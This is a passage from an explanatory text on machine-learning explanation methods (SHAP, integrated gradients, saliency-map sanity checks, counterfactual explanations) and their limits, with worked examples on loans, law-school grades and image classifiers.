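This matches the classifier's wolf probability exactly for the full photograph (0.9) and the fully grey one (0.1), where LIME's formula gave 0.97 and 0.53. Kernel SHAP therefore removes the need to choose a kernel width, but someone still has to choose the patches and the covering colour. With many features, the software can only use a random sample of the possible copies, so its results are estimates.

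Tree SHAP is a faster method for models that add up the outputs of many decision trees, which are common in finance and medicine. The linearity property lets it explain each tree separately and add the results. At a split on a known feature, Tree SHAP follows the branch that the input would take. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training cases that went each way. The output at the end of a path depends only on the features along that path, so the algorithm can track the share of sets of each size that reach each endpoint without listing the sets. Lundberg and colleagues report that this explains one output of a model with 1,000 trees and 100 features in 0.08 seconds. In *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) made the calculation up to ten times faster on ordinary processors, and XGBoost, a popular library for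 tree models, has adopted their code.

Following tree paths is a third way of filling in missing features, and its results depend on how the tree is built. Two different trees can compute the postcode model's score, x₁, for every input. If one splits only on postcode, Tree SHAP gives postcode 0.5 and ethnicity 0, as marginal filling does. If the other splits on ethnicity first and then on postcode in both branches, the values are 0.3 and 0.2, as with conditional filling. Wettenstein and colleagues acknowledge that the path method can explain equivalent trees differently, but they say it is the most widely used version because it is so fast. According to SHAP's documentation, its tree software by default uses marginal filling if the user supplies a set of background records and tree paths if not, so leaving out these optional records can change what the results mean.

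### What a value of 0.2 means

Like other attributions, Shapley values depend on the baseline. In the two-input example, x₁ gets 1 if the only background record is (0, 0), and 0 if the only record is (1, 1). If half the records are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1), it gets 1/2. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) recommends averaging over many background records as more accurate than using a single baseline. But Kumar and colleagues object that the average output may be one that no real case could have. The function f never outputs 1/2, so few people would ask why it gave 1 instead of 1/2.

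Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a single baseline chosen to suit the purpose. For a refused loan, they suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on anything she can't change. In the bank example, this could be a 32-year-old with an income of $60,000 and a balance of $10,000, who scores 66. The refused applicant scores 14 points lower, with attributions of −8 for income, −6 for balance and 0 for age. Integrated gradients, a related method, also uses a single baseline but moves all the inputs towards their actual values together.

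Shapley values also have units, which aren't always those of the output people see. For an XGBoost model that sorts cases into two classes, the SHAP software by default explains the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. Adding 0.2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to about 55%, but one of 90% to only about 92%.

In a linear model with marginal filling, a feature's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by its distance from the average. So even in the right units, a value of 0.2 doesn't mean that raising the feature by one unit adds 0.2 to the output. If the weight is 0.05 and the feature is 4 units above average, the value is 0.2, but one more unit adds 0.05. The value is also 0.2 if the weight is −0.1 and the feature is 2 units below average, though one more unit then lowers the output by 0.1.

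In other models, a feature may have no fixed effect per unit. Kumar and colleagues give the example of f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, and the Shapley value of x is also 2. Since the value is positive and x is above average, this person might try to raise x, but 2 is already the maximum output and any change in x would lower it.

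A feature's Shapley value, like its LIME weight, needn't match the effect of removing the feature. For the patient with a fever and a cough, fever has a value of 30, but without the fever the model's output would drop from 80 to 0. The 30 is an average over the orders in which features can be added, while most readers probably want just one comparison. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP values represent, yet used them to decide whether a model was ready for use.

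## Image networks with scrambled weights: testing whether an explanation follows the model

Shapley values take a lot of computation for photographs, which have thousands of pixels, so researchers often use gradients to explain image networks instead. A pixel's gradient is the rate at which the output changes as the pixel's value increases slightly. Colouring every pixel by its gradient gives a heat map, or saliency map. Heat maps often look convincing because they tend to outline the object in the picture. In 2018, a team mostly from Google tested whether such outlines reflect anything a network has learned by replacing the network's weights with random numbers and drawing the heat maps again.

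### When the gradient is zero but the input matters

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example of a network with a single input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A network built from ReLUs can have an output that rises from 0 to 1 as its input x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, because a small change in x doesn't change the output. But x still matters, since the output would be 0 if x were 0.

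Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. It then multiplies the average by the distance the feature has moved:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so the average is 1/2 and the attribution is 2 × 1/2 = 1. For a real network, software estimates the average using the gradients at 20 to 300 points on the line.

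The attribution of 1 equals the change in the output. With integrated gradients, the attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up the small changes along a path gives the total change.

Shapley values have the same property (under the name "efficiency") but can divide the total differently. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, which is smaller all along the line. Shapley values give each input 1/2, because the output stays at 0 until both have moved from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective. They also offered a proof that their method is unique in certain respects. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023),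 in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others have since found counterexamples, and prove corrected versions under different conditions.

Sundararajan and colleagues relied on mathematical properties because they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a bad explanation from a bad model. If a heat map highlights the wrong part of a picture, the fault could be in the explanation or in the model.

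### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised a test that doesn't require knowing the correct heat map. They took Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, working from the output back towards the pixels. At each stage they redrew the heat maps and compared them with the originals. A fully scrambled network retains nothing it learned, so a heat map that depends on that learning should change.

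| Method | How it works | After scrambling |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Shows the gradient for each pixel | Changed |
| GradCAM | Uses gradients at a late layer to draw a coarse map | Changed |
| Guided Backprop | Calculates gradients but discards negative values at each ReLU | Barely changed |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the previous two maps | Barely changed |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value | Bird still visible, signs changed |
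| Integrated gradients | Averages gradients from a baseline, usually a black image | Bird still visible, signs changed |

The bird stays visible in the last two because both methods multiply by the picture itself. Consider a linear model with four pixels and a black baseline, for which both methods give each pixel its value times its weight:

| Pixel value | Learned weight | Attribution | Random weight | Attribution |
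|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 8 | −0.4 | −3.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 | −0.3 | −3 |

The two pictures look the same if you compare only the size of the attributions, with two dark pixels and two bright ones in each. But both signs have flipped, so a pixel that counted in favour of the output now counts against it. Adebayo and colleagues found the same thing with Inception. The pixels kept much of their original ranking when they ignored signs, but the correlation with that ranking fell to zero almost as soon as they began scrambling the weights when they included signs.

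They also trained networks on data with randomly shuffled labels. These networks could memorise the training pictures but did no better than guessing on new ones. For a network trained on handwritten digits, the gradient and GradCAM maps changed substantially, while Guided Backprop still highlighted most of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Its pictures look strikingly like some of the heat maps.

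"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" concluded that a method whose maps don't respond to the weights can't help find faults in what the network learned. Passing the test shows only that a method's maps depend on the weights in some way, and they could still highlight the wrong pixels.

### Later tests of the test

Even when a method fails the test, the failure may reflect the pictures more than the method. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a correct heat map should highlight it, and a random network may respond to it too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe this as confounding, because the choice of task affects both the trained network and the pictures used to test it, much as Cheryl's potassium deficiency affected both her breakfast and her migraines.

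They therefore made images for which the correct explanation was known. Each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and its label depended only on the photograph from one group of classes (here the espresso). In their examples, Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for a network with random weights. On this task, Guided Backprop passed the test as clearly as the plain gradient did.

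Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, also found problems with the scoring. The less similar a method's maps are before and after scrambling, the better it scores. But two images of random noise are about as dissimilar as possible, so a method that ignored the network and drew noise would score very well. Gradients in deep networks are themselves noisy, which helps explain their good scores.

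Scrambling from the output backwards also leaves much of the network's behaviour intact at first. If the early layers don't respond to a patch of plain grass, no later layer can respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave it blank before and after the scrambling. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one layer of a network with connections that skip layers, its scores for 1,000 types of object remained clearly correlated with the original scores, so a faithful explanation should not change much.

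They then blurred the regions that each method rated highest in 1,000 photographs and measured how far the network's output fell. Guided Backprop did substantially better than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, the reverse of its result in the scrambling test. This test is imperfect too, because blurred photographs are also unnatural. Binder and colleagues recommend using scrambling only to check whether a map responds to the weights at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

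Recent results also depend on how researchers measure similarity. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) scrambled a network for medical images that produces its own heat maps. On one common measure, the maps before and after scrambling had a similarity of 0.963 out of 1, but only 11% of the patches in the top tenth were the same, about what chance would give. *Playing the network backward* (2026) found a similar conflict for LIME and Kernel SHAP, which divide an image into patches whose outlines stay the same whatever the network does. On two networks, their maps kept a structural similarity of about 0.86 after scrambling, although the ranking of pixels had changed a great deal.

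Researchers still use the test, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) includes it as one of several diagnostics and cites its shortcomings. Sarpong and Commey list integrated gradients as passing the test, and warn that results vary with the software, the network and the data.

### Methods that agree with one another

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether it is reasonable to trust an explanation because several methods agree on it, when nobody knows the correct one. They used a tool that separates the activity inside GPT-2 Small, an early language model, into thousands of patterns. They trained a small neural network to judge from 116 of these patterns whether a sentence from a film review was positive. They then used three attribution methods to rank the patterns by their contribution to the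 network's judgements.

Next they intervened. They increased each pattern inside GPT-2 and measured how far this shifted the model's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word. The methods' rankings had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but their correlations with the measured effects were much lower:

| Method | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
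| Integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Gradient × input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

Only the two values of 0.28 are clearly different from zero. The methods partly indicated which patterns mattered, but not whether a pattern made the model more positive or negative.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also tried a linear classifier in place of the small neural network. For a linear model, the three methods reduce to the same formula, so they agreed perfectly. But their correlation with the measured effects was still 0.26 for size and −0.05 for direction. Agreement between methods that share most of their arithmetic is therefore weak evidence that their explanations are right.

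The attributions may still be right about the classifiers despite the low correlations, because they explained the classifiers' outputs, whereas the interventions changed GPT-2's own predictions. A pattern may matter to one and not the other. The experiment also covers only one small model, one layer and one task. Still, it shows that an explanation of a classifier attached to a language model doesn't necessarily hold for the language model itself.

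In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences and checked whether the methods could identify the patterns that had changed. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked a changed pattern above an unchanged one about 79% of the time. When they deleted a sentence's only emotional word, it did so 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

Disagreement can also come from differences between models. When two features are nearly duplicates, equally accurate models may rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can then be faithful, stable and complete at once. If one model relies more on the first feature and another on the second, any single ranking of the two will be wrong about one of the models.

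### What an attribution can rule out

Even a correctly calculated attribution may not answer the reader's question. Here are three models with one input. The second is the ReLU example, and the third rises to 2 and then falls.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Output at 2 | Effect of raising x slightly from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x/2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Output rises |
| f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | No change |
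| f(x) = 2x up to x = 1, then 3 − x | 0 | 2 | 1 | Output falls |

For the input 2 and the baseline 0, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give x an attribution of 1 in all three models. This follows from completeness, because x is the only feature and the output rises from 0 to 1. Someone who sees only the attribution can't tell whether increasing x further would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. The plain gradient at x = 2 is 0.5, 0 and −1 in the three models, which correctly shows the effect of a small enough change in each.

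*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for any method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's attribution comes only from its own function. If a type of model is flexible enough, as most neural networks are, any attribution for a feature is compatible with any behaviour of the model near the input. No rule for reading the attributions is then guaranteed to beat random guessing about whether raising a feature raises the output.

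The theorem concerns the worst case among all possible models, so attribution methods might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight data sets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing at predicting which direction of change in a feature would raise the output. Gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but no method did much better than chance for individual pixels in images.

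Mistakes of this kind can affect medical research. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the survival results. But a value can also be close to zero because positive and negative effects cancel out. Bilodeau and colleagues advise deciding exactly which question to answer, then running the model many times on suitably altered inputs, as the bank can do with the loan applicant's income.

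*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an explanation of one output reveals anything about a model's other outputs. The analysis starts with all the models a person considers possible. Seeing the output for one case rules out every model that would have given a different output, and seeing the explanation then rules out every model that would have had a different explanation. The paper defines an explanation as informative if seeing it can also narrow down the predictions for a random sample of other cases. Ruling out models isn't enough if the remaining ones could still make every combination of predictions that was possible before.

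For example, if a model with one input is known to be a straight line, its output and gradient at one point determine it completely, so the gradient is informative. But suppose the model may depart from a straight line by up to 0.001. Then it could be

f(x) = x + 0.001 × sin(10,000x)

This function is almost identical to f(x) = x, but its gradient at 0 is 11 instead of 1. With a minus sign in place of the plus, the gradient would be −9. Tiny wiggles can produce any gradient, so the gradient at one point no longer limits the predictions elsewhere.

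Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other methods. SHAP with marginal filling is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative if the depth has a known limit. A counterfactual, meaning an input with a different output, is also uninformative for trees of unlimited depth unless it is guaranteed to be the nearest such input. With that guarantee, every closer input must have the original output.

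These theorems apply to tabular data and to people who know very little about the model. They don't imply that the explanations are false. A bank that knows its model is a shallow tree can learn something from SHAP, but an applicant who knows nothing about the model can't unless the bank also tells her how simple or stable it is. She also has to trust the bank, because a developer can build a model so that its explanations are misleading.

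### Readable models and the case for explanations in medicine

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that important decisions should rely on models people can read, rather than on explanations of black box models. Rudin reasons that a completely faithful explanation would be identical to the model, so nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the reader may not know which cases it gets wrong.

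This argument is strongest against explanations meant as simplified copies of a model. It is weaker against a narrow claim, such as that an income of $62,500 would have changed the bank's decision, because such a claim can be entirely true without reproducing the rest of the model. But narrow claims may leave out what people most need to know. Rudin shows two nearly identical heat maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps show which parts of the photograph the network used, but not why those pixels suggest a husky rather than a flute.

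Rudin also denies that readable models are usually less accurate, at least for data with meaningful features such as age or income. The main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information. On data from Broward County, Florida, a short list of rules was about as accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

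- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences;
- anyone with more than three previous offences.

A short list is easier to fill in correctly. If clerks make a mistake in 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake.

Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use an unreadable model when a readable one performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require companies to report how accurate readable alternatives are. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter version in which the organisation using the model must prove that no readable model has similar accuracy. That would be hard to prove, because failing to find such a model doesn't show that none exists. Rudin acknowledges that good readable models take time and expertise to build, and that readability is much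 harder to define for images.

Some of the best evidence for post hoc explanations comes from medical imaging. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites an experiment in which radiologists used AI to look for lung lesions on chest X-rays. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they also saw heat maps, and they were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. Hatherley and colleagues add that people rely on human experts' explanations even though these often don't match how the experts reached their judgements. Scientists likewise learn from simplified models that are not literally true.

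The experiment is good evidence that heat maps can help doctors, but it doesn't show that the maps were faithful. A map might help just by directing a radiologist's attention to the right part of the lung. The benefit isn't reliable, since Hatherley and colleagues also cite studies in which explanations made human-AI teams perform worse or made people rely on AI too much. They suggest asking doctors to make their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. Rudin's main proposal would not rule out the X-ray system unless someone built a readable model that found lesions equally well.

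## A law school grade predictor: how counterfactual explanations are computed

A counterfactual explanation, unlike an attribution, specifies a change that would alter the output, so anyone who can run the model can check it in one step. Finding the change is harder. Wachter and colleagues treated this as a search problem and tested their method on the 941-weight network that predicts law students' first-year grades.

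The network's inputs are a student's grade-point average (GPA) before law school, law school entrance test score, and race (0 for white, 1 for black). An output of 0 means an average first-year grade. Wachter and colleagues knew that models trained on these data tend to be biased against black students. They asked, for each of five students, what would have to be different for the network to predict an average grade.

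### Training in reverse

To train a network, researchers keep the data fixed and adjust the weights. To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues keep the weights fixed and adjust the data. They look for the altered input x′ that makes this total as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the student's real data and y′ is the desired output. The first term penalizes missing the desired output, and d(x, x′) penalizes moving away from the real data. λ sets how much the first penalty counts relative to the second.

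The case of the refused loan applicant shows what λ does. She scores 52 and needs 62. Suppose that only her income can change. If it rises by c thousand dollars and d is c², the total is λ(0.8c − 10)² + c².

| λ | Best rise in income | New score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4,880 | 55.9 |
| 10 | $10,810 | 60.6 |
| 100 | $12,310 | 61.8 |
| 1,000 | $12,480 | 61.98 |

When λ is small, missing the target is penalized less than changing the income. Wachter and colleagues therefore solve the problem repeatedly, increasing λ each time, until the output is close enough to the target. Here the answer approaches $12,500, the exact rise she needs.

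A formula this simple doesn't require a search. For a neural network, a computer starts from a random x′ and improves it in small steps, using the same software that trains networks. The search can get stuck at an x′ that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several starting points and keep the best result.

### How to measure a small change

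The result depends heavily on the distance d. One of the five students is black, with a GPA of 3.3 and a test score of 28, and the network's prediction is −0.77. Wachter and colleagues got these counterfactuals for this student:

| Distance | GPA | Test score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Real data) | 3.3 | 28.0 | 1 |
| Squared changes | 3.5 | 28.1 | −0.3 |
| Squared changes, race must be 0 or 1 | 5.3 | 28.9 | 0 |
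| Squared changes divided by standard deviation, race must be 0 or 1 | 3.4 | 33.4 | 0 |
| Absolute changes divided by typical spread, race must be 0 or 1 | 3.3 | 33.5 | 0 |

The search treats race like any other number, so it can return a meaningless value such as −0.3. To prevent this, Wachter and colleagues ran the search once with race set to 0 and once with race set to 1, then kept the closer answer. Some of the counterfactual GPAs were still impossible. One student's was 5.3, which is off the usual four-point scale, and two others were −1.6 and 8.4. With plain squared changes, the search penalizes a one-point change in GPA as much as a one-point change in test score, although GPAs vary much less than test scores. Dividing each squared change by a measure of that feature's spread corrects this.

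The last row uses the distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend as a first choice:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which is the median distance between people's values for that feature and the feature's median. For incomes of 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90 thousand dollars, the median is 60, the distances from it are 30, 15, 0, 15 and 30, and the MAD is 15. If the highest earner made 200 thousand instead of 90, the MAD would still be 15, while the standard deviation would rise from 21 to 61.

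Absolute changes also tend to produce shorter explanations than squared changes, because squaring makes one large change add more to the distance than several small changes with the same total. For the loan applicant, the closest counterfactual by squared distance raises her income by $4,700, her balance by $5,870 and her age by a year and a half. With absolute changes, the closest counterfactual changes only the feature that adds the most points per unit of distance. Without scaling, that is her balance, which has to rise by $10,000.

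Scaling can affect which feature the search changes, even when the bank's formula and the applicant stay the same. Suppose the MAD is $15,000 for income, $5,000 for balance and ten years for age. A change of one MAD then moves the score by 12 points for income, 5 for balance and 2.5 for age, so the search raises her income to $62,500 and leaves her balance unchanged.

### When race changes and when it doesn't

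With the recommended distance, the counterfactuals for all five students leave GPA unchanged:

| Student | Prediction | Test score | What would give an average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, GPA 3.1 | 0.17 | 39.0 | A test score of 34.0 |
| White, GPA 3.7 | 0.54 | 48.0 | A test score of 32.4 |
| Black, GPA 3.3 | −0.77 | 28.0 | A test score of 33.5 and being white |
| Black, GPA 2.4 | −0.83 | 28.5 | A test score of 35.8 and being white |
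| White, GPA 2.7 | −0.57 | 18.3 | A test score of 34.9 |

The first two students have lower test scores in their counterfactuals because their predictions are above average.

For both black students, the counterfactual changes their race, which shows that the network's predictions for them depend on race. Every change adds to the distance, so if race made no difference, the same counterfactual without the change in race would have been closer.

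A counterfactual that leaves out race doesn't show that race was irrelevant to the prediction. The white students' counterfactuals don't mention race, but they come from the same network as those that do. The last student in the table has a lower GPA and a much lower test score than the first black student, yet gets a higher prediction. If race is the reason, making this student black would move the prediction further from the target, so the search wouldn't select that change. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual describes only some of the facts a decision depends on.

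A better test for one student is to change only their race and run the network again. To detect bias across a population, Wachter and colleagues recommend statistical analysis of many decisions rather than explanations of single ones.

### The search that fools image classifiers

Computer scientists were already using this kind of search to attack image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, shows that the same formula can produce both counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples. In one of his examples, a few random dots around a handwritten 0 can make a postal service's software read it as a 5.

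Images are vulnerable partly because they have so many inputs. A simple model might score a 28 × 28 greyscale image for "5" by adding up its pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1 and a weight of 1 or −1. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.01, each in the direction that helps, raises the score by 7.84, while changing one pixel by the maximum of 1 raises it by only 1. The squared distance is about 0.08 for the first change and 1 for the second, so the search selects the first, which is too small for people to see.

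*Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent, and derives limits on how much their results can differ. Freiesleben argues that the concepts still differ, because an adversarial example must be misclassified and a counterfactual need not be. He imagines a bank that asks applicants how many pets they have. If declaring two extra pets would get an applicant the loan, she can trick the bank by declaring them, although nothing about her has changed. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) instead traces the difference to whether the inputs mean something to people, as income does but a single pixel doesn't.

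An adversarial example is still a true counterfactual about the model, since the software would have given a different output, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what makes a 5 look different from a 0. Wachter and colleagues suggest that such images lie slightly outside the space of real images, and conclude that a counterfactual has to be possible as well as close. In a second example, on diabetes risk, they kept each value within the range in the training data. That isn't enough for images, because each pixel can have an ordinary value while the whole picture is unnatural.

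Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlow*, therefore add a condition. The altered input must be reasonably likely among real examples of the target class:

minimise d(x, x′), where f(x′) = y′ and q(x′) ≥ ε

Here q(x′) is the likelihood of x′ in the target class and ε is the lowest likelihood allowed. Nobody knows q for photographs, so the method trains a second network to turn an image of one class into a realistic image of another. On handwritten digits, the results keep the slant and thickness of the original strokes. But the explanation then depends on the second network as well as the classifier.

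The condition can also hide faults. If the postal software treats stray dots as evidence for a 5, a search limited to realistic digits may never reveal this. The engineers who maintain the software would learn more from the adversarial example.

### Choosing among thousands of true answers

Even with a plausibility condition, one output has many counterfactuals. Searches from different starting points often end at different inputs, and Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several of these. *Explanation Hacking* (Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, 2024) notes that a complex model may have thousands for a single decision. It describes a 65-year-old whose loan application fails. In the closest counterfactual, the applicant is slightly younger and gets the loan. In another, the applicant gets it by having $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income. Both are true, but the second conceals that age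 counted most. A bank that gives only the second also makes the refusal look like the applicant's responsibility.

A lender can affect the choice without meaning to. Barocas and colleagues point out that when features are scaled by their spread, their relative weights depend on the lender's data. A year in the same job may count as much as $5,000 of income at one lender and $10,000 at another. Suppose an applicant could qualify at either with $7,000 more income or one more year in her job. The first lender would tell her to wait a year, and the second would tell her to earn more. Neither lender's distance measure accounts for how hard each change would be for her.

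Most lenders set an interest rate as well as accepting or refusing applicants, so they also have to choose which rate the counterfactual should lead to. Barocas and colleagues warn that a lender could choose the rate that earns it the most. They also worry that a search for easy changes will hide a decision's dependence on race, because nobody can change their race.

There is only weak evidence that people generally prefer the closest counterfactual, so their preferences give little reason to use it as the default. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a pilot study of 20 people in which the preferred counterfactual matched the closest one in only 64% of cases.

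Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals for qualities such as plausibility and detail. They compared the ratings with seven standard measures, including the number of features changed, the distance from the original case, and the distance from the five nearest cases in the training data. Across all 85 counterfactuals, six of the measures had correlations with overall ratings between −0.1 and 0.1. The seventh, a score that compares how close the altered case is to the new class and to the other classes, had a correlation of 0.31.

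Preferences differed by topic, which these averages don't show. People tended to prefer fewer and smaller changes for a model that separates edible from poisonous mushrooms. For a model that predicts obesity, they preferred explanations that covered more of the important features. The study had 25 to 30 counterfactuals per topic, so it could reliably detect only large effects.

### What one counterfactual leaves out

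The search changes each input as if it had no effect on the others. Wachter and colleagues give several reasons for not using a causal model. One is that people can use counterfactuals to check their records for mistakes. If a clerk enters a student's test score wrongly, the error doesn't change the student's GPA, so treating the inputs as independent is reasonable. Another is that a causal model is hard to build. In the diabetes example, it would have to describe how age, body mass index and number of pregnancies affect one another. Wachter and colleagues accept that such a model could help a doctor choose a treatment.

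White and Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, make a different objection, which applies even to someone who only wants to understand the model. A bank refuses Mr Jones, who earns $32,000, and tells him that he would have got the loan with $35,000. He still doesn't know whether his score rises steadily with income or jumps at $35,000, or whether $34,000 would be enough if he also took a business degree. White and Garcez compare this to a physicist who lists what would happen in a few cases but never looks for the equation.

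They draw on the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that a causal explanation needs a general relationship as well as particular facts. From that relationship, we can work out what would happen under a range of interventions. For a model, this relationship is an equation linking the inputs to the output, at least for cases similar to the one in question. The equation doesn't have to describe how income and education affect each other in real life.

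CLEAR fits an equation to the model's outputs near the case, much as LIME does, and checks it against real counterfactuals. In one example, a network gives a person a 26% probability of earning more than $50,000 a year. Changing the person's entry to "married" raises this to 57%, while CLEAR's equation predicts 61%. The equation covers many more possible changes than a list of counterfactuals could, but its answers are approximate, whereas a counterfactual gives the network's exact output for a single change.

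To find out how the bank's model treats income, Mr Jones needs the equation or a chance to try other values. A complicated equation may not help him much. White and Garcez suggest simpler summaries for bank customers.

### Can people predict the system better?

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, tested whether counterfactuals help people predict a system's decisions. They used 127 volunteers and an imaginary app that judges whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used a standard formula with five inputs: amount of alcohol, time spent drinking, body weight, gender, and whether the person's stomach was full.

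The volunteers first judged 40 cases and saw the app's answer after each one. One group also saw a counterfactual, for example, that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of five. Another group saw a causal statement, for example, that John was over the limit because he drank five units. The control group saw only the answer. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without answers or explanations. Half of all the cases were over the limit, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

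| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal statement | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Answer only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group gave about two more correct answers in every 40 than the control group. This difference is too large to put down to chance, but it is small for a simple app with familiar inputs. The causal group's accuracy didn't differ clearly from that of either other group. Even so, people were much more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causal statements and trusted the app more after seeing them, so satisfaction is a poor measure of how much people have learned.

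The benefit may disappear with a more complicated model. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 236 people into four groups and showed them an AI's predictions of Dutch house prices, based on ten features. One group saw no explanations, and the others saw SHAP values, ordinary counterfactuals, or counterfactuals that gave a range for each feature instead of a single value. After 20 houses, the participants guessed the AI's predictions for 20 more, and saw the correct answer and any explanation after each guess. No group did significantly better than any other.

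The ranges did help with another task, in which people saw the AI's prediction and had to estimate the true price. Those who saw ranges were more accurate than those who saw no explanation. For ordinary counterfactuals, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the three kinds of explanation, although they call the ranges superior.

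Counterfactuals can also give people false beliefs about the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022) report in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* that people who read counterfactuals about an AI that predicts salaries became more likely to think that its inputs, including owning an office plant, affect what someone earns.

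## One decision with three inputs: explaining how and explaining why

Attributions and counterfactuals can disagree about which inputs mattered most, even when both are correct. The reason is easiest to see in a rule small enough to check completely. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, give this one:

approve if 0.4 × x₁ + 0.1 × x₂ + 0.1 × x₃ ≥ 0.5

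Each input is 0 or 1. Suppose a bank uses the rule to decide on loans, where x₁ is 1 if the applicant has a steady job, x₂ is 1 if she has savings, and x₃ is 1 if she has a guarantor (someone who promises to repay the loan if she can't). If she has all three, her score is 0.6 and she gets the loan.

### One approval, worked out completely

Only three of the eight combinations lead to approval: all three inputs (0.6), a job and savings (0.5), and a job and a guarantor (0.5). A job alone scores 0.4, and savings and a guarantor without a job score 0.2. In effect, the bank requires a job plus at least one of the other two.

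The Shapley value calculation starts with a baseline applicant whose three inputs are all 0 and changes them to 1 in every possible order.

| Order of changes | Input that turns refusal into approval |
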